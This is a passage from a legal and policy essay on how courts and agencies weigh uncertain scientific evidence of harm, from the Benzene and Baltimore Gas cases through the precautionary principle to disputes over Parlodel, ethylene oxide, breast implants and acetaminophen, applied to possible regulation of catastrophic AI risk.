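Two of the justices who voted with Stevens would have restricted the agency for other reasons. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the Benzene case, Justice Lewis Powell thought that the rule's costs also had to bear a reasonable relation to its benefits, and Justice William Rehnquist thought that Congress had given OSHA too little guidance. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, accused Stevens's group of ignoring the plain meaning of the statute. Justice Harry Blackmun, who wrote *Daubert* thirteen years later, joined Marshall's dissent and was prepared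 to let the agency act on evidence that five of his colleagues found inadequate.

Stevens also suggested how an agency could handle risks it cannot yet call significant. OSHA could set an exposure limit it was able to justify and require medical tests for workers exposed to less, which would show whether the limit was too high. The agency later did something similar in cottonseed mills. The Department of Justice told the courts that every medical expert agreed the dust had some biological effect and recommended monitoring workers' health, but that OSHA had not found enough evidence of significant risk to lower exposure limits. OSHA required the medical checks anyway, and the D.C. Circuit upheld them in *National Cottonseed Products Association v. Brock* (1987). So an agency may need less evidence to demand information than to restrict an activity.

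An AI regulator could find the Benzene test hard to apply. A one-in-a-thousand risk has a clear meaning when thousands of people breathe the same vapor. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, the regulator would have to show that the chance of disaster is probably at least some modest level, with no past cases to count. But the test comes from one workplace statute, and Congress or a state could write a different test for AI.

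### Nuclear waste and the frontier of science

While EPA and OSHA wanted to restrict something dangerous, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted to keep licensing power plants before anyone had built a permanent store for their waste. It adopted a rule that licensing boards should assume the waste would never leak once it was sealed underground, so the danger of such a leak could never count against a plant.

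The Commission acknowledged that water might reach the waste because of an earthquake fault, a meteor strike or human intrusion. At the U.S. Supreme Court, the government's lawyer said the Commission had studied a direct hit by a meteorite a mile and a quarter wide, which would contaminate land for about 11 miles around the site. The Commission planned to bury the waste in salt beds, where cracks tend to close, and it called the evidence that it would find a suitable site "tentative but favorable".

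The D.C. Circuit held that the no-leak assumption was arbitrary because it kept the uncertainty from affecting any licensing decision. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed without dissent in *Baltimore Gas* (1983). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor noted that the Commission had disclosed the risks and had been pessimistic elsewhere in the same calculation, where it assumed that all the radioactive gas in the spent fuel would escape before the storage site was sealed. She wrote that the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where judges should generally defer most to the agency (quoted in Ballotpedia's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*).

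O'Connor did not find that the waste would stay put, though no party had seriously disputed that it probably would. More than forty years later, the United States has no permanent storage site for spent fuel from its power plants.

*Baltimore Gas* shows that judicial deference to agencies also protects reassuring forecasts, so it can work against people who want strong AI regulation, even though they sometimes treat it as an advantage. If an agency considered the evidence on AI catastrophe and explained why it thought the danger too remote to regulate, a court would probably let that decision stand.

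### How closely do judges look?

Judges usually apply one of two tests to an agency's evidence. The "substantial evidence" test requires evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. The "arbitrary and capricious" test requires the agency to have considered the relevant factors and avoided a clear error of judgment. Devra Lee Davis, in *The "Shotgun Wedding" of Science and Law* (1985), doubted that the two tests differ much in practice when the agency is assessing a risk.

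She gave the example of a dispute over asbestos. OSHA had set a new limit of two fibers per milliliter of air but gave employers four years to meet it, and unions sued over the delay. A professor at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine said that nothing above two fibers could be justified. The chief of medical research at a Cleveland hospital said there was no evidence that asbestos in itself causes cancer. Judge Carl McGowan concluded that the court could not review OSHA's choice as if it were an ordinary finding of fact, but could insist that the agency identify the policy considerations behind it.

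This approach has a drawback. In *Science, Agencies, and the Courts* (Elliott, Raul and colleagues, 2001), a panel discussion among administrative lawyers, Donald Elliott argued that agencies present political choices as scientific ones because judges defer most to science. Elliott was EPA's general counsel from 1989 to 1991 and could not remember a meeting with the agency's head in which anyone discussed the underlying science at length. One insider's memory is limited evidence, and Elliott conceded that science might still set the range of options. But the incentive he described is real and would exist in an AI agency.

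Deference also has limits, which Elliott illustrated with chloroform in drinking water. EPA kept a goal of zero after its own scientists had accepted that very small amounts have no significant effect, and the D.C. Circuit overturned the decision. EPA's power to regulate when the science was unsettled did not allow it to ignore a conclusion its scientists had reached.

Since Elliott spoke, the law has also changed on a point that mattered in *Ethyl*, where Wright gave "great deference" to EPA's reading of "will endanger". In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges still defer to agencies' factual predictions, but an agency that wants to act on a small probability now needs clearer authority from Congress.

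### The former rule on unlikely catastrophes

For almost forty years, one federal regulation directly addressed unlikely disasters. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions, and the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued regulations on how to do it. At first, an agency that lacked important information had to describe the worst case. In 1986 the council replaced this with a narrower duty to discuss effects with catastrophic consequences "even if their probability of occurrence is low", but only if the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence, was not based on "pure conjecture" and was within "the rule of reason".

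The regulation also required agencies to address gaps in their knowledge. They had to obtain essential missing information unless the cost was exorbitant. In that case, they had to admit the gap, explain why it mattered, summarize the credible evidence and evaluate the danger using "theoretical approaches or research methods generally accepted in the scientific community". The requirement of general acceptance resembles the *Frye* test, but the regulation allowed theoretical approaches, so agencies could consider a catastrophe that had never happened before.

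Sancho and Wagner sued over CERN's collider under this statute. If Judge Gillmor had reached the merits, she might have had to decide whether the black-hole theory was credible science or pure conjecture. Even if they had won, the government would only have had to write a report, because the statute does not require an agency to choose the safer option.

The council removed the rule in 2025 for a reason unrelated to catastrophes. President Trump had revoked the 1977 executive order requiring the council to issue regulations, and the council concluded that without the order it might lack the power to bind other agencies. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) therefore removed all of its regulations, effective April 11, 2025. A final rule of the same name (2026) confirmed the removal without changes.

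The statute still requires agencies to use reliable data and consider "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but each agency now writes its own procedures. It is less clear than before whether an unlikely catastrophe counts as reasonably foreseeable. The council did not say that the old evidence test was unworkable, so a legislature could still borrow its wording.

### Precaution, weak and strong

European and international law approach the same problem through the precautionary principle. It has many versions, and the differences between them matter.

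The governments that met at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro agreed on a mild version of the precautionary principle. They declared that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one excuse for delay but does not require governments to act, and they can reject any measure that costs too much.

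A group of scientists, lawyers and activists adopted a much stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference center in Wisconsin in 1998. Under their statement, people should take precautions when an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established, and whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof. OSHA's cancer policy worked in a similar way until the Supreme Court rejected it. Russell's argument about extinction risk also shifts the burden of proof to AI developers.

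Neither text states how much evidence of a threat is enough. A European court gave an answer in *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002). The European Union had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic farmers fed to animals to speed their growth, because resistant bacteria might spread to people and make a related human medicine useless. Pfizer, the only producer, pointed out that the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk. The court upheld the ban, holding that officials could disagree with the committee if they gave scientific reasons of their own, and that they did not have to wait until the harm was proven.

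But the judges also held that a government may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk based on conjecture that no one has scientifically verified. The available data must adequately support the risk, even if they do not prove it. Wright's remark about hunches and the American rule against pure conjecture set almost the same lower limit, although these judges and officials disagreed about much else.

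### Does precaution forbid everything?

The law professor Cass Sunstein considers the strong version of the principle incoherent. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argued that if any threat of harm is enough to forbid a choice, the principle forbids every available choice, because regulation creates risks too. Banning genetically modified crops may prevent ecological damage but leave people hungry, and blocking nuclear power may prevent an accident but increase coal burning. Sunstein wrote that people think the principle gives guidance only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. He had few objections to mild versions like Rio's.

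The history of leaded gasoline partly supports him. After refiners reduced lead, many turned to an additive called MTBE to raise octane, and it later leaked into groundwater across the country. Congress had foreseen this kind of problem and required EPA, before prohibiting an additive, to find that the likely replacement would not endanger health as much.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answers Sunstein by restricting the principle. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he defends Wald's minimax rule, but only under three conditions from John Rawls. Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must be ones that could lead to unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, which excludes Pascal's mugger.

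These conditions avoid Sunstein's paradox because they rarely hold for both an activity and its prohibition. AI meets the first condition fairly well. The second is much harder to meet, because many people care a lot about the medicines and wealth that advanced AI might bring, and someone with an incurable disease may not consider slower progress a small loss. Gardiner's principle therefore more clearly supports a measure that preserves most of these benefits than a long halt.

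Daniel Steel, another philosopher, keeps the principle broader. His *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) says that each use of the principle must specify how much evidence is required, how serious the harm must be and what precaution follows. He also requires consistency, which means the precaution must pass the same test as the activity it restricts. If a government would restrict an activity because there is a scientifically plausible way it could cause a catastrophe, it must check whether the restriction could plausibly cause one as bad. Among the precautions that pass, it should choose the least costly.

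Steel's test is useful because it requires each side to apply one standard of evidence to both dangers. Someone who accepts an untested argument that AI could escape human control cannot dismiss an equally plausible argument that strict national rules would give a more reckless country the lead, and vice versa. But the test doesn't determine how strict the standard should be, so a government could choose one that only the danger it fears would meet. Sunstein's complaint defeats a precautionary principle that any conceivable harm can trigger, but it has little force against one that requires credible evidence and examines the precaution as carefully as the activity.

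### When judges review a legislature's forecast

A legislature needs less evidence than an agency does. If a law restricts no constitutional right that judges specially protect, it only has to be rational. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court said that such a law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Judges don't ask why the legislators actually passed it.

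Courts ask for more evidence when a law affects speech. In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations because it predicted that cable would otherwise drive many stations out of business. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny, a test for laws that burden speech for reasons unrelated to what people say. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that legislators often have to forecast events without complete data and that courts owe their predictions "substantial deference". But Congress must have drawn "reasonable inferences based on substantial evidence", and the justices were not satisfied that it had.

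The justices sent the case back, and the parties spent 18 months assembling tens of thousands of pages of evidence. In 1997 the Court upheld the law by five votes to four. Kennedy explained that the Court had to decide whether Congress's conclusion was reasonable and had substantial support, not whether it was correct, so no expert had to prove that the stations would fail.

The Court did not defer in this way to California's legislators when they barred the sale of violent video games to minors. Because the law restricted games based on their content, the Court applied strict scrutiny in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Court that the state had to identify an "actual problem" and show that restricting speech was necessary to solve it. The state's psychologists had found correlations between violent games and aggression, but the effects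 were small. California argued that *Turner* allowed it to rely on a reasonable prediction. Scalia answered that because the state bore the risk of uncertainty, "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the justices returned to the gentler approach. Congress had ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the video app or lose access to the American market, partly because China's government might use it to collect data on about 170 million Americans. TikTok replied that China had easier ways to spy. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech, found that Congress's concern about data was unrelated to the content of the videos, and applied intermediate scrutiny. Relying on *Turner*, they unanimously upheld the law based on a forecast of what a foreign government might do. They also stressed that their decision was narrow and involved national security, so it would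 be less useful to a state legislature than to Congress.

### Challenging an AI safety law

No single standard would govern a challenge to an AI safety statute, because such a statute can contain several kinds of provision:

| Provision | Probable test | What the government would need |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing, security measures or confidential incident reports | Rational basis | A conceivable reason for the law |
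| Limits on publishing a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned | Intermediate scrutiny, if judges treat weights as speech | Reasonable inferences from substantial evidence |
| Public reports in which a company assesses its own catastrophic risks | Unsettled, from lenient review to strict scrutiny | From a reasonable link to a public interest up to proof of an actual problem |
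| Limits on the opinions or subjects a model may discuss | Strict scrutiny | Proof of an actual problem that no milder law would solve |

Most rules aimed at catastrophe belong in the first row, where a plausible argument about how AI could cause a disaster would probably be enough. Among these rules, requirements to publish risk reports are the most open to legal challenge. Courts are lenient when a law makes a company disclose plain facts, such as the ingredients in a product. But in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online companies report on how their services might harm children, because it forced them to give opinions on a contested subject. An AI developer could raise the same objection to a duty to publish its views on catastrophe. The state would reply that it wants to know about the safety of a product, and its reply would be stronger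 if it asked for test results and procedures instead of opinions.

A careful legislature would therefore build a record even where the law doesn't require one. The record could include experiments on models, incident reports and testimony from people like Russell. Under *Turner*, judges would ask whether the record as a whole made the legislature's forecast reasonable, rather than screen each witness under Rule 702.

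As of early October 2026, no one appears to have tested this in court by challenging a statute aimed at catastrophic AI risk, such as California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025, but over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. That month, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws on grounds that include interference with interstate commerce and conflict with federal law. A judge could strike down a safety statute on either ground without considering whether the danger is real.

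## Have regulators acted on evidence that courts excluded?

An agency can act on less proof than a plaintiff needs to win a lawsuit, and enough time has passed to judge how well this has worked for some medicines and chemicals. In four American disputes, regulators restricted a product or warned people about it, while a federal judge who reviewed much the same evidence barred experts from telling a jury that the product caused an illness. Later research confirmed a danger in one dispute, found little sign of the feared illness in two, and never settled the fourth.

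### Parlodel

Parlodel is a brand of bromocriptine, a drug that stops the body from making the hormone that drives milk production. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1980 for new mothers who did not want to breastfeed. Doctors later reported strokes and seizures in some women who took it. In August 1994 the FDA proposed to withdraw its approval for this use, and it did so in January 1995, after the manufacturer gave up its right to a hearing.

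Tina Glastetter took Parlodel after her third child was born in August 1993. Two weeks after the birth, at 36, she had a stroke caused by bleeding in the brain. She was overweight and had smoked heavily, so there were other possible causes. Her two experts reasoned that Parlodel narrows the arteries, that this raises blood pressure, and that high blood pressure can cause such a stroke. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, thought this reasoning appeared sound but that nobody had proved its first step.

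The opinion, published on FindLaw as *Glastetter v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corporation*, assesses each kind of evidence separately. Doctors' reports of individual patients did little to rule out other causes. Related drugs narrow arteries, but a small change in a molecule can change its effects. None of the animal studies had linked the drug to this kind of stroke. In a few patients, doctors had stopped the drug or given it again and watched what happened. The appeals judges thought this evidence was stronger than the trial judge had, but still within his discretion to reject. There were no reliable epidemiological studies supporting or refuting the link, since few new mothers have strokes and no one could ethically cause them in an experiment.

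Glastetter also relied on the FDA's decision. The judges replied that the FDA had weighed the drug's risks against its "limited benefits", which had no bearing on whether it could cause a stroke. They added that the FDA removes drugs "upon a lesser showing of harm" than a lawsuit's more-likely-than-not standard requires. They upheld the exclusion of her experts, and she lost without a trial.

Other judges disagreed with each other about similar evidence. In *Globetti v. Sandoz* (2000), a federal court in Alabama admitted testimony from experts who blamed Parlodel for a new mother's heart attack. In 2002, the Tenth Circuit sided with the manufacturer in a suit by Dee and Don Hollander.

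Researchers have never settled whether Parlodel caused these strokes. European regulators reviewed bromocriptine in 2014 and advised doctors to use it to stop lactation only for medical reasons, such as after the loss of a baby. The FDA's decision still looks sensible, because the drug's benefit was small, sparing most women some days of discomfort. By Kaplan's formula, even a modest chance that the drug caused strokes was enough to justify withdrawing it.

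### Ethylene oxide

The Eighth Circuit also quoted a remark about regulators' "preventive perspective" from *Allen v. Pennsylvania Engineering Corp.* (1996), a decision by another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit. Walter Allen had worked in maintenance at a Louisiana hospital that used ethylene oxide, a gas for sterilizing medical equipment that heat would damage. He died of brain cancer, and his family blamed the gas.

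Regulators had already acted against ethylene oxide. In 1984, OSHA cut the limit in workplace air from 50 parts per million to 1, relying on cancers in laboratory animals and reports of leukemia among workers. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the gas as a human carcinogen in 1994.

The Fifth Circuit nevertheless upheld the exclusion of the family's experts. No study of people had found a statistically significant link between ethylene oxide and brain cancer. Rats exposed to the gas had developed brain tumors, but mice had not, and there was no evidence of how much of the gas Allen had breathed. The judges wrote that an agency's threshold of proof is "reasonably lower than that appropriate in tort law", because an agency is trying to prevent harm, while a plaintiff has to prove who caused it.

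The evidence against ethylene oxide later grew. Government researchers followed about 18,000 workers at American sterilizing plants. Overall, the workers died of cancer no more often than the general public, but among the most heavily exposed, men had more blood and lymphatic cancers and women had more breast cancer. Relying largely on that research, EPA concluded in 2016 that inhaling the gas causes cancer in people. Texas regulators studied the same workers and estimated a far smaller risk, so the size of the danger is still disputed.

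OSHA had therefore acted early against a real hazard. The Fifth Circuit may also have been right, though, because later studies have not shown a clear increase in brain cancer. An agency can limit workers' exposure without knowing which cancer the gas causes, but Allen's family had to show that it causes brain cancer.

As the evidence improved, some plaintiffs won. In 2022 an Illinois jury awarded $363 million to Sue Kamuda, who had breast cancer and lived near a sterilizing plant. Two months later, another jury sided with the company that ran the plant in a suit by a woman with leukemia.

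Judges still disagree about how closely to screen experts. Lee Ann Sommerville, who lived near a chemical plant in South Charleston, West Virginia, sued Union Carbide for the cost of regular medical checks. West Virginia allows such claims by people who are not ill but whose exposure has raised their risk of disease. The trial judge excluded an engineer's model of how much gas had reached nearby homes. The Fourth Circuit reversed that decision in 2025 because it thought the company's objections to the engineer's data concerned the weight of his testimony rather than its admissibility. Union Carbide argued that this was the wrong standard under Rule 702. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on May 26, 2026 (Mealey's, 2026), which does not mean it endorsed the Fourth Circuit's reasoning.

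### Silicone breast implants

OSHA let hospitals keep using ethylene oxide under a stricter limit, but the FDA took silicone breast implants off the general market. Companies had sold them since the 1960s, before federal law required evidence that medical devices were safe. Doctors had described women with implants who developed lupus, scleroderma and other connective tissue diseases. The FDA eventually demanded data from the makers, who by law had to show that the implants were safe. Its commissioner, David Kessler, decided that they had failed to do so, though he did not claim that the implants caused disease. In April 1992 he restricted the implants to women in clinical studies, mainly those who needed reconstruction after cancer surgery.

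In court, the women had the burden of proof, but some won early cases. A jury awarded Mariann Hopkins $7.3 million in 1991, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict three years later. By the time Judge Robert Jones considered the science in *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare* (1996), researchers had compared many women with and without implants.

Judge Jones appointed independent scientists to advise him, then excluded the plaintiffs' expert testimony on connective tissue disease. He required evidence that implants at least doubled the risk, the same threshold that decided whether Ana Brandt's claim could reach a jury. A large survey of women in the health professions had found that those with implants reported these diseases only 24 percent more often than those without. Even if implants caused the whole difference, they would account for only about one in five cases among women with implants. An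 official deciding whether to warn patients might still care about a 24 percent increase, if it were real.

Silicone breast implants probably did not cause the connective tissue diseases that women blamed on them. Judge Sam Pointer, who was managing thousands of federal lawsuits over the implants, appointed a panel of four scientists, who reported in 1998 that they had found no convincing link. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, reached the same conclusion a year later. It was more concerned about ruptures and painful hardening around the implants, which often led to further surgery. In November 2006 the FDA approved silicone implants from two companies, on condition that each follow about 40,000 women for ten years.

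Kessler had asked whether the makers of silicone implants knew enough about their own product, and they did not. The fourteen-year restriction looks like a false positive if it is judged instead by whether the implants caused connective tissue disease. In 2011 the FDA reported a possible link between implants and a rare cancer of the immune system, which was not among the diseases the plaintiffs in *Hall* had sued over. Researchers traced the cancer mainly to implants with a textured surface, and Allergan recalled its textured implants in 2019 at the agency's request.

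The restriction did harm as well. Women who wanted silicone implants for cosmetic reasons had to accept ones filled with salt water, and many who already had silicone implants were frightened. FDA officials had said only that nobody had shown the implants to be safe, but Marcia Angell, an editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argued in *Science on Trial* (1996) that people took the decision as proof that they were dangerous.

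### Acetaminophen and autism

The FDA faced a similar problem of public understanding when it warned about acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol. Some studies have found autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) slightly more often in children whose mothers took it while pregnant. But both conditions run in families. In one study cited in the review *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder*, women with a higher genetic risk of ADHD were somewhat more likely to take the drug late in pregnancy. Their children could inherit that risk, so acetaminophen might appear to cause ADHD that the children would have developed anyway.

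In 2021 a group of scientists and doctors called for pregnant women to use acetaminophen cautiously, at the lowest effective dose and for the shortest possible time. They did not claim that the drug causes autism or ADHD, and the main American association of obstetricians told doctors not to change their practice. Within months, families began suing manufacturers and retailers for failing to warn them of a risk of those conditions, according to the Second Circuit's *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co.; Phippen v. Walgreen Co* (2026). The families would have to prove that the drug caused the conditions, although the scientists had offered their evidence only as a reason for caution.

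Their leading expert was Andrea Baccarelli, dean of Harvard's school of public health. He applied the Bradford Hill criteria, which epidemiologists use to judge whether a statistical link is causal. The criteria include the strength of the link, its consistency across studies and whether it grows with the dose. Judge Denise Cote excluded him and the families' four other experts in 2023. She faulted Baccarelli for analyzing autism and ADHD together and for favoring studies that supported him. She wrote that the experts' analyses served to "obfuscate the weakness of the evidence", according to Legal Newsline's *Full 2nd Circuit will be asked to revisit Tylenol-autism case*. Her ruling ended about 550 lawsuits.

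The following year, Swedish researchers published a study of nearly 2.5 million children. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a review that uses the drug's other common name, describes the study as the best evidence available. The researchers found a small association across the whole population, but it disappeared when they compared siblings whose mother had taken the drug in one pregnancy and not in another. This suggests that something the siblings shared, such as genes, explains the association.

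The Swedish study is less conclusive than its size suggests. The researchers counted about 186,000 children, or 7.5 percent, as exposed, but according to the Second Circuit's opinion, about half of pregnant women take acetaminophen. Unless Swedish women use it much less, the records missed many users, and counting exposed children as unexposed could hide a real effect. Baccarelli also argued that sibling comparisons generally understate the association. Still, more recent research supports the study's finding of no link, including another sibling study described in *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again* (Cunningham 2026).

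The FDA had reviewed the question repeatedly since 2014 and each time found the studies too limited and inconsistent to determine whether the drug was to blame. In September 2025 it still began the process of changing the drug's label, and told physicians in a letter (FDA, 2025) that use during pregnancy "may be associated" with autism and ADHD. The White House quoted Baccarelli in its announcement, two years after Cote excluded his testimony.

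In its press release, the FDA conceded that no one had established a causal relationship. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said in the release that the precautionary principle might lead many women to avoid the drug, but that the choice was theirs. On television, however, he claimed there was overwhelming evidence that the drug was a cause, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists. President Trump told pregnant women not to take it. The European Medicines Agency and the World Health Organization continued to support its use.

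After the FDA linked acetaminophen to autism, emergency doctors prescribed significantly less of it to pregnant women, according to a *Lancet* study described in HealthDay's *TikTok Flooded With Misinformation After FDA Linked Painkiller With Autism* (2026). That could be harmful because, according to the FDA's own press release, high fevers can endanger a fetus, and aspirin and ibuprofen have well-documented harmful effects. In June 2026 the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine recommended acetaminophen as the "first-line" treatment for pain and fever in pregnancy, according to The Highland County Press' *New medical guidance affirms Tylenol safety during pregnancy*. HealthDay still called the label change "proposed" that October.

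### The appeal over Tylenol

The families' lawyers sent the government's statements to the Second Circuit, which was considering their appeal. Reed Smith, a law firm, predicted that the judges would not be impressed, because the FDA had acknowledged that causation was unproven. But on July 13, 2026, the court ruled for the families, holding that Cote should have admitted Baccarelli and two of the other experts.

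Judge Guido Calabresi's opinion relied on how scientists work outside court rather than on the government's announcement. Other researchers had analyzed autism and ADHD together, and both the FDA and Johnson & Johnson's own scientists had examined a broad group of developmental outcomes. Cote had accused Baccarelli of treating two sibling studies differently without explaining why, but the appeals judges found his explanation in his report. They thought she had taken sides on questions about which reasonable scientists disagree. The FDA's methods helped to show that an expert's approach was normal in his field, whereas its conclusion had carried almost no weight in *Glastetter*.

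The judges still upheld the exclusion of two experts. Stan Louie, a professor of pharmacy, had testified that taking the drug for at least 28 days doubled the risk of both conditions. The studies he cited had compared women who took none with a group who had taken it for four weeks to a whole pregnancy. An average for that group does not show the risk at 28 days. The other expert, Robert Cabrera, had not explained how much weight he gave each of the Bradford Hill criteria.

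Alexander (2026), in *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal*, argues that the court weakened the 2023 amendment to Rule 702 by asking whether experts used accepted methods instead of whether they applied them reliably. That is not quite fair, because the judges excluded Louie and Cabrera for applying their methods badly. But his concern is reasonable, because if experts can avoid exclusion by giving a plausible reason for discounting each unfavorable study, a judge will find it hard to exclude a skilled expert. Calabresi admitted that testing reliability without judging correctness is "easier said than done".

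*2nd Circ. Denies Rehearing In Tylenol Autism Suits* (Varona, 2026) reports that the Second Circuit denied a rehearing on October 16, 2026. The lawsuits therefore go back to the trial court, but the families have not shown that the drug harmed anyone. The appeals judges considered only the evidence before Cote, and they suggested that she might ask the experts to address the many studies published since. The law has become more favorable to the families, but they could still lose before trial, and the scientific evidence for their claims has weakened.

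Courts can be less cautious about evidence than regulators, and can act before them. Calabresi wrote that he and his colleagues were "certainly not deciding" how policymakers should regulate acetaminophen. But they also rejected the companies' argument that federal labeling rules prevented them from adding a warning about autism. If a jury found that the drug caused autism, it could therefore hold the companies liable for omitting a warning that the FDA had never required.

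### When did the lower standard work?

Four disputes can't show how often regulators are right, especially since these are notable because courts and agencies disagreed. They do show that a court's exclusion of an expert is poor evidence that a product is safe. The Fifth Circuit, for example, excluded testimony about a gas that EPA later found to cause cancers other than the one in the case. An agency's action is also poor evidence that a product is dangerous, as the dispute over silicone implants showed.

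Acting on weak evidence was reasonable in some of these disputes because people lost little if the suspicion was wrong. New mothers could manage without Parlodel, and hospitals could go on using ethylene oxide. But a pregnant woman with a high fever has no good substitute for acetaminophen. Weak evidence might justify telling her doctor about the research, but it does not justify telling her to avoid the drug. The FDA came close to making that distinction in its press release, but the president ignored it.

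Cross-examination might have helped, because a lawyer could have asked Makary to reconcile his claim on television with his agency's press release, just as OpenAI's lawyers questioned Russell about the limits of his testimony. But stricter screening would not have removed the disagreement, because Cote and the appeals judges read the same expert reports and reached different conclusions.

Large numbers of people had already used or worked with all four products, so researchers could compare those people with others and correct a mistaken decision, even if it took decades. Researchers can study harms that chatbots may already be causing in the same way, but they can't study a predicted catastrophe such as human extinction like this. If a government restricted advanced AI and no catastrophe followed, it would be hard to tell whether the restriction had worked or the danger had never been real.

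## Should agencies be held to the courtroom standard?

A company that persuades a judge to exclude an expert may still face a federal rule based on the same expert's research. Some lawyers consider this a defect in the law and want judges to examine the science behind agencies' rules much as they examine expert witnesses, a proposal known as regulatory *Daubert*. Raul and Dwyer (2003), who were working with the law firm Sidley Austin, set it out in detail in *Regulatory Daubert* and directed it mainly at EPA.

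### The case for stricter review

Their first argument is about fairness. If private litigants are entitled to reliable science, the public should be too, because a lawsuit usually affects a few parties, while one EPA rule can cost billions of dollars and affect millions of people. That is a good reason to review rules carefully, but it does not show that judges should be quicker to strike them down, because wrongly blocking a health rule can also hurt millions of people.

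They also argue that existing law points this way. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, requires "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence" in trial-like proceedings, but agencies make most of their rules by publishing a proposal and inviting comments. *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) gives the argument firmer support. In that case, the Supreme Court rejected the government's decision to drop a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seatbelts, because the agency had not adequately explained its reasons. The Court said an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection" between the facts and its choice.

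Raul and Dwyer complain that many judges stop asking such questions once an agency calls an issue scientific. In a 1978 case over PCBs, the chemicals at issue in *Joiner*, the federal appeals court in Washington said it would uphold EPA's factual conclusions even if most of the evidence did not support them. In 1994 the same court was stricter. EPA had used a model of how gases spread to classify a chemical as a high-risk air pollutant, although the chemical was a solid at the relevant temperatures, and the judges struck the classification down. The authors want all judges to review science as closely as that, by asking six questions:

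1. Did the agency use reliable and scientifically valid methods?
2. Was the evidence relevant to the issue it had to decide?
3. Did it disclose its scientific assumptions and the uncertainties?
4. Does the evidence support its conclusion?
5. Did it consider all the important factors?
6. Did it reason from the facts to its choice?

Suppose EPA limited PCBs because of a study linking them to skin cancer. A manufacturer could argue that the researchers used poor statistics or ignored other likely causes of the cancers. The judge could ask EPA to respond to these criticisms, but could not run her own analysis, prescribe a better method or order the agency to hold new hearings. If EPA passed all six tests, she would have to defer to it even if she preferred another reasonable view.

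If the agency failed, the authors think a judge should normally cancel its decision. A judge can instead leave the decision in force while the agency tries to explain it. The Washington court did this in a 1999 case about medical waste incinerators, even though it wrote that EPA's method "looks hopelessly irrational." The choice matters a great deal for a safety rule, because a judge who misunderstands the science does less harm if the rule stays in place.

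Raul and Dwyer describe their proposal as modest, and most of their questions do resemble what *State Farm* already requires. Their first question is the main addition. By 2003, two courts had declined to apply *Daubert* to agencies, and one had called such review "intrusive, undeferential, and not required".

### Secondhand smoke

One of the authors' examples of courts finding flaws in agency science is a ruling that has since been overturned. EPA had classified secondhand smoke as a cause of cancer in people. Tobacco companies and growers sued, and in 1998 a federal judge in North Carolina rejected the classification. He found that EPA had committed itself to a conclusion before starting the research and had then "cherry picked" its data. An appeals court reversed him in 2002 without considering the science, because EPA's report was not the kind of final decision that courts can review.

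In 2006 the US Surgeon General concluded that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer in people who have never smoked. The judge could still have been right that EPA took shortcuts in reaching the same conclusion, but close judicial review nearly discredited a sound warning.

### Many weak studies

Thomas McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, calls regulatory *Daubert* a "profoundly bad idea". In *Daubert and the proper role for the courts* (2005), he argues that it would stop agencies from weighing all the evidence together and make them defend each study separately, which he calls a "corpuscular" approach. He adds that companies would benefit from finding flaws in individual studies and exaggerating them.

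If a judge discards each study because it proves little by itself, an official can lose evidence that is strong in combination. Suppose the official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a chemical is dangerous. Five studies then suggest that it is, and each result is twice as likely if the chemical is dangerous as if it is not. One such study raises the probability only to about 18 percent, but all five together raise it to about 78 percent.

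This calculation assumes that the studies are independent. If all five research teams relied on the same faulty exposure records, their combined evidence might be little better than that of one study, so it is useful for a lawyer to expose a shared flaw.

Raul and Dwyer could reply that their fourth question concerns the evidence as a whole. But they would also let companies challenge the methods of individual studies, and a company with a large legal budget would challenge every study it could. Even in ordinary lawsuits, judges disagree about whether to assess studies separately or together. In *Joiner*, the Supreme Court considered the studies one by one and found each inadequate. In *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products* (2011), a federal appeals court allowed an expert to weigh several lines of evidence together.

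### Choices that no experiment can test

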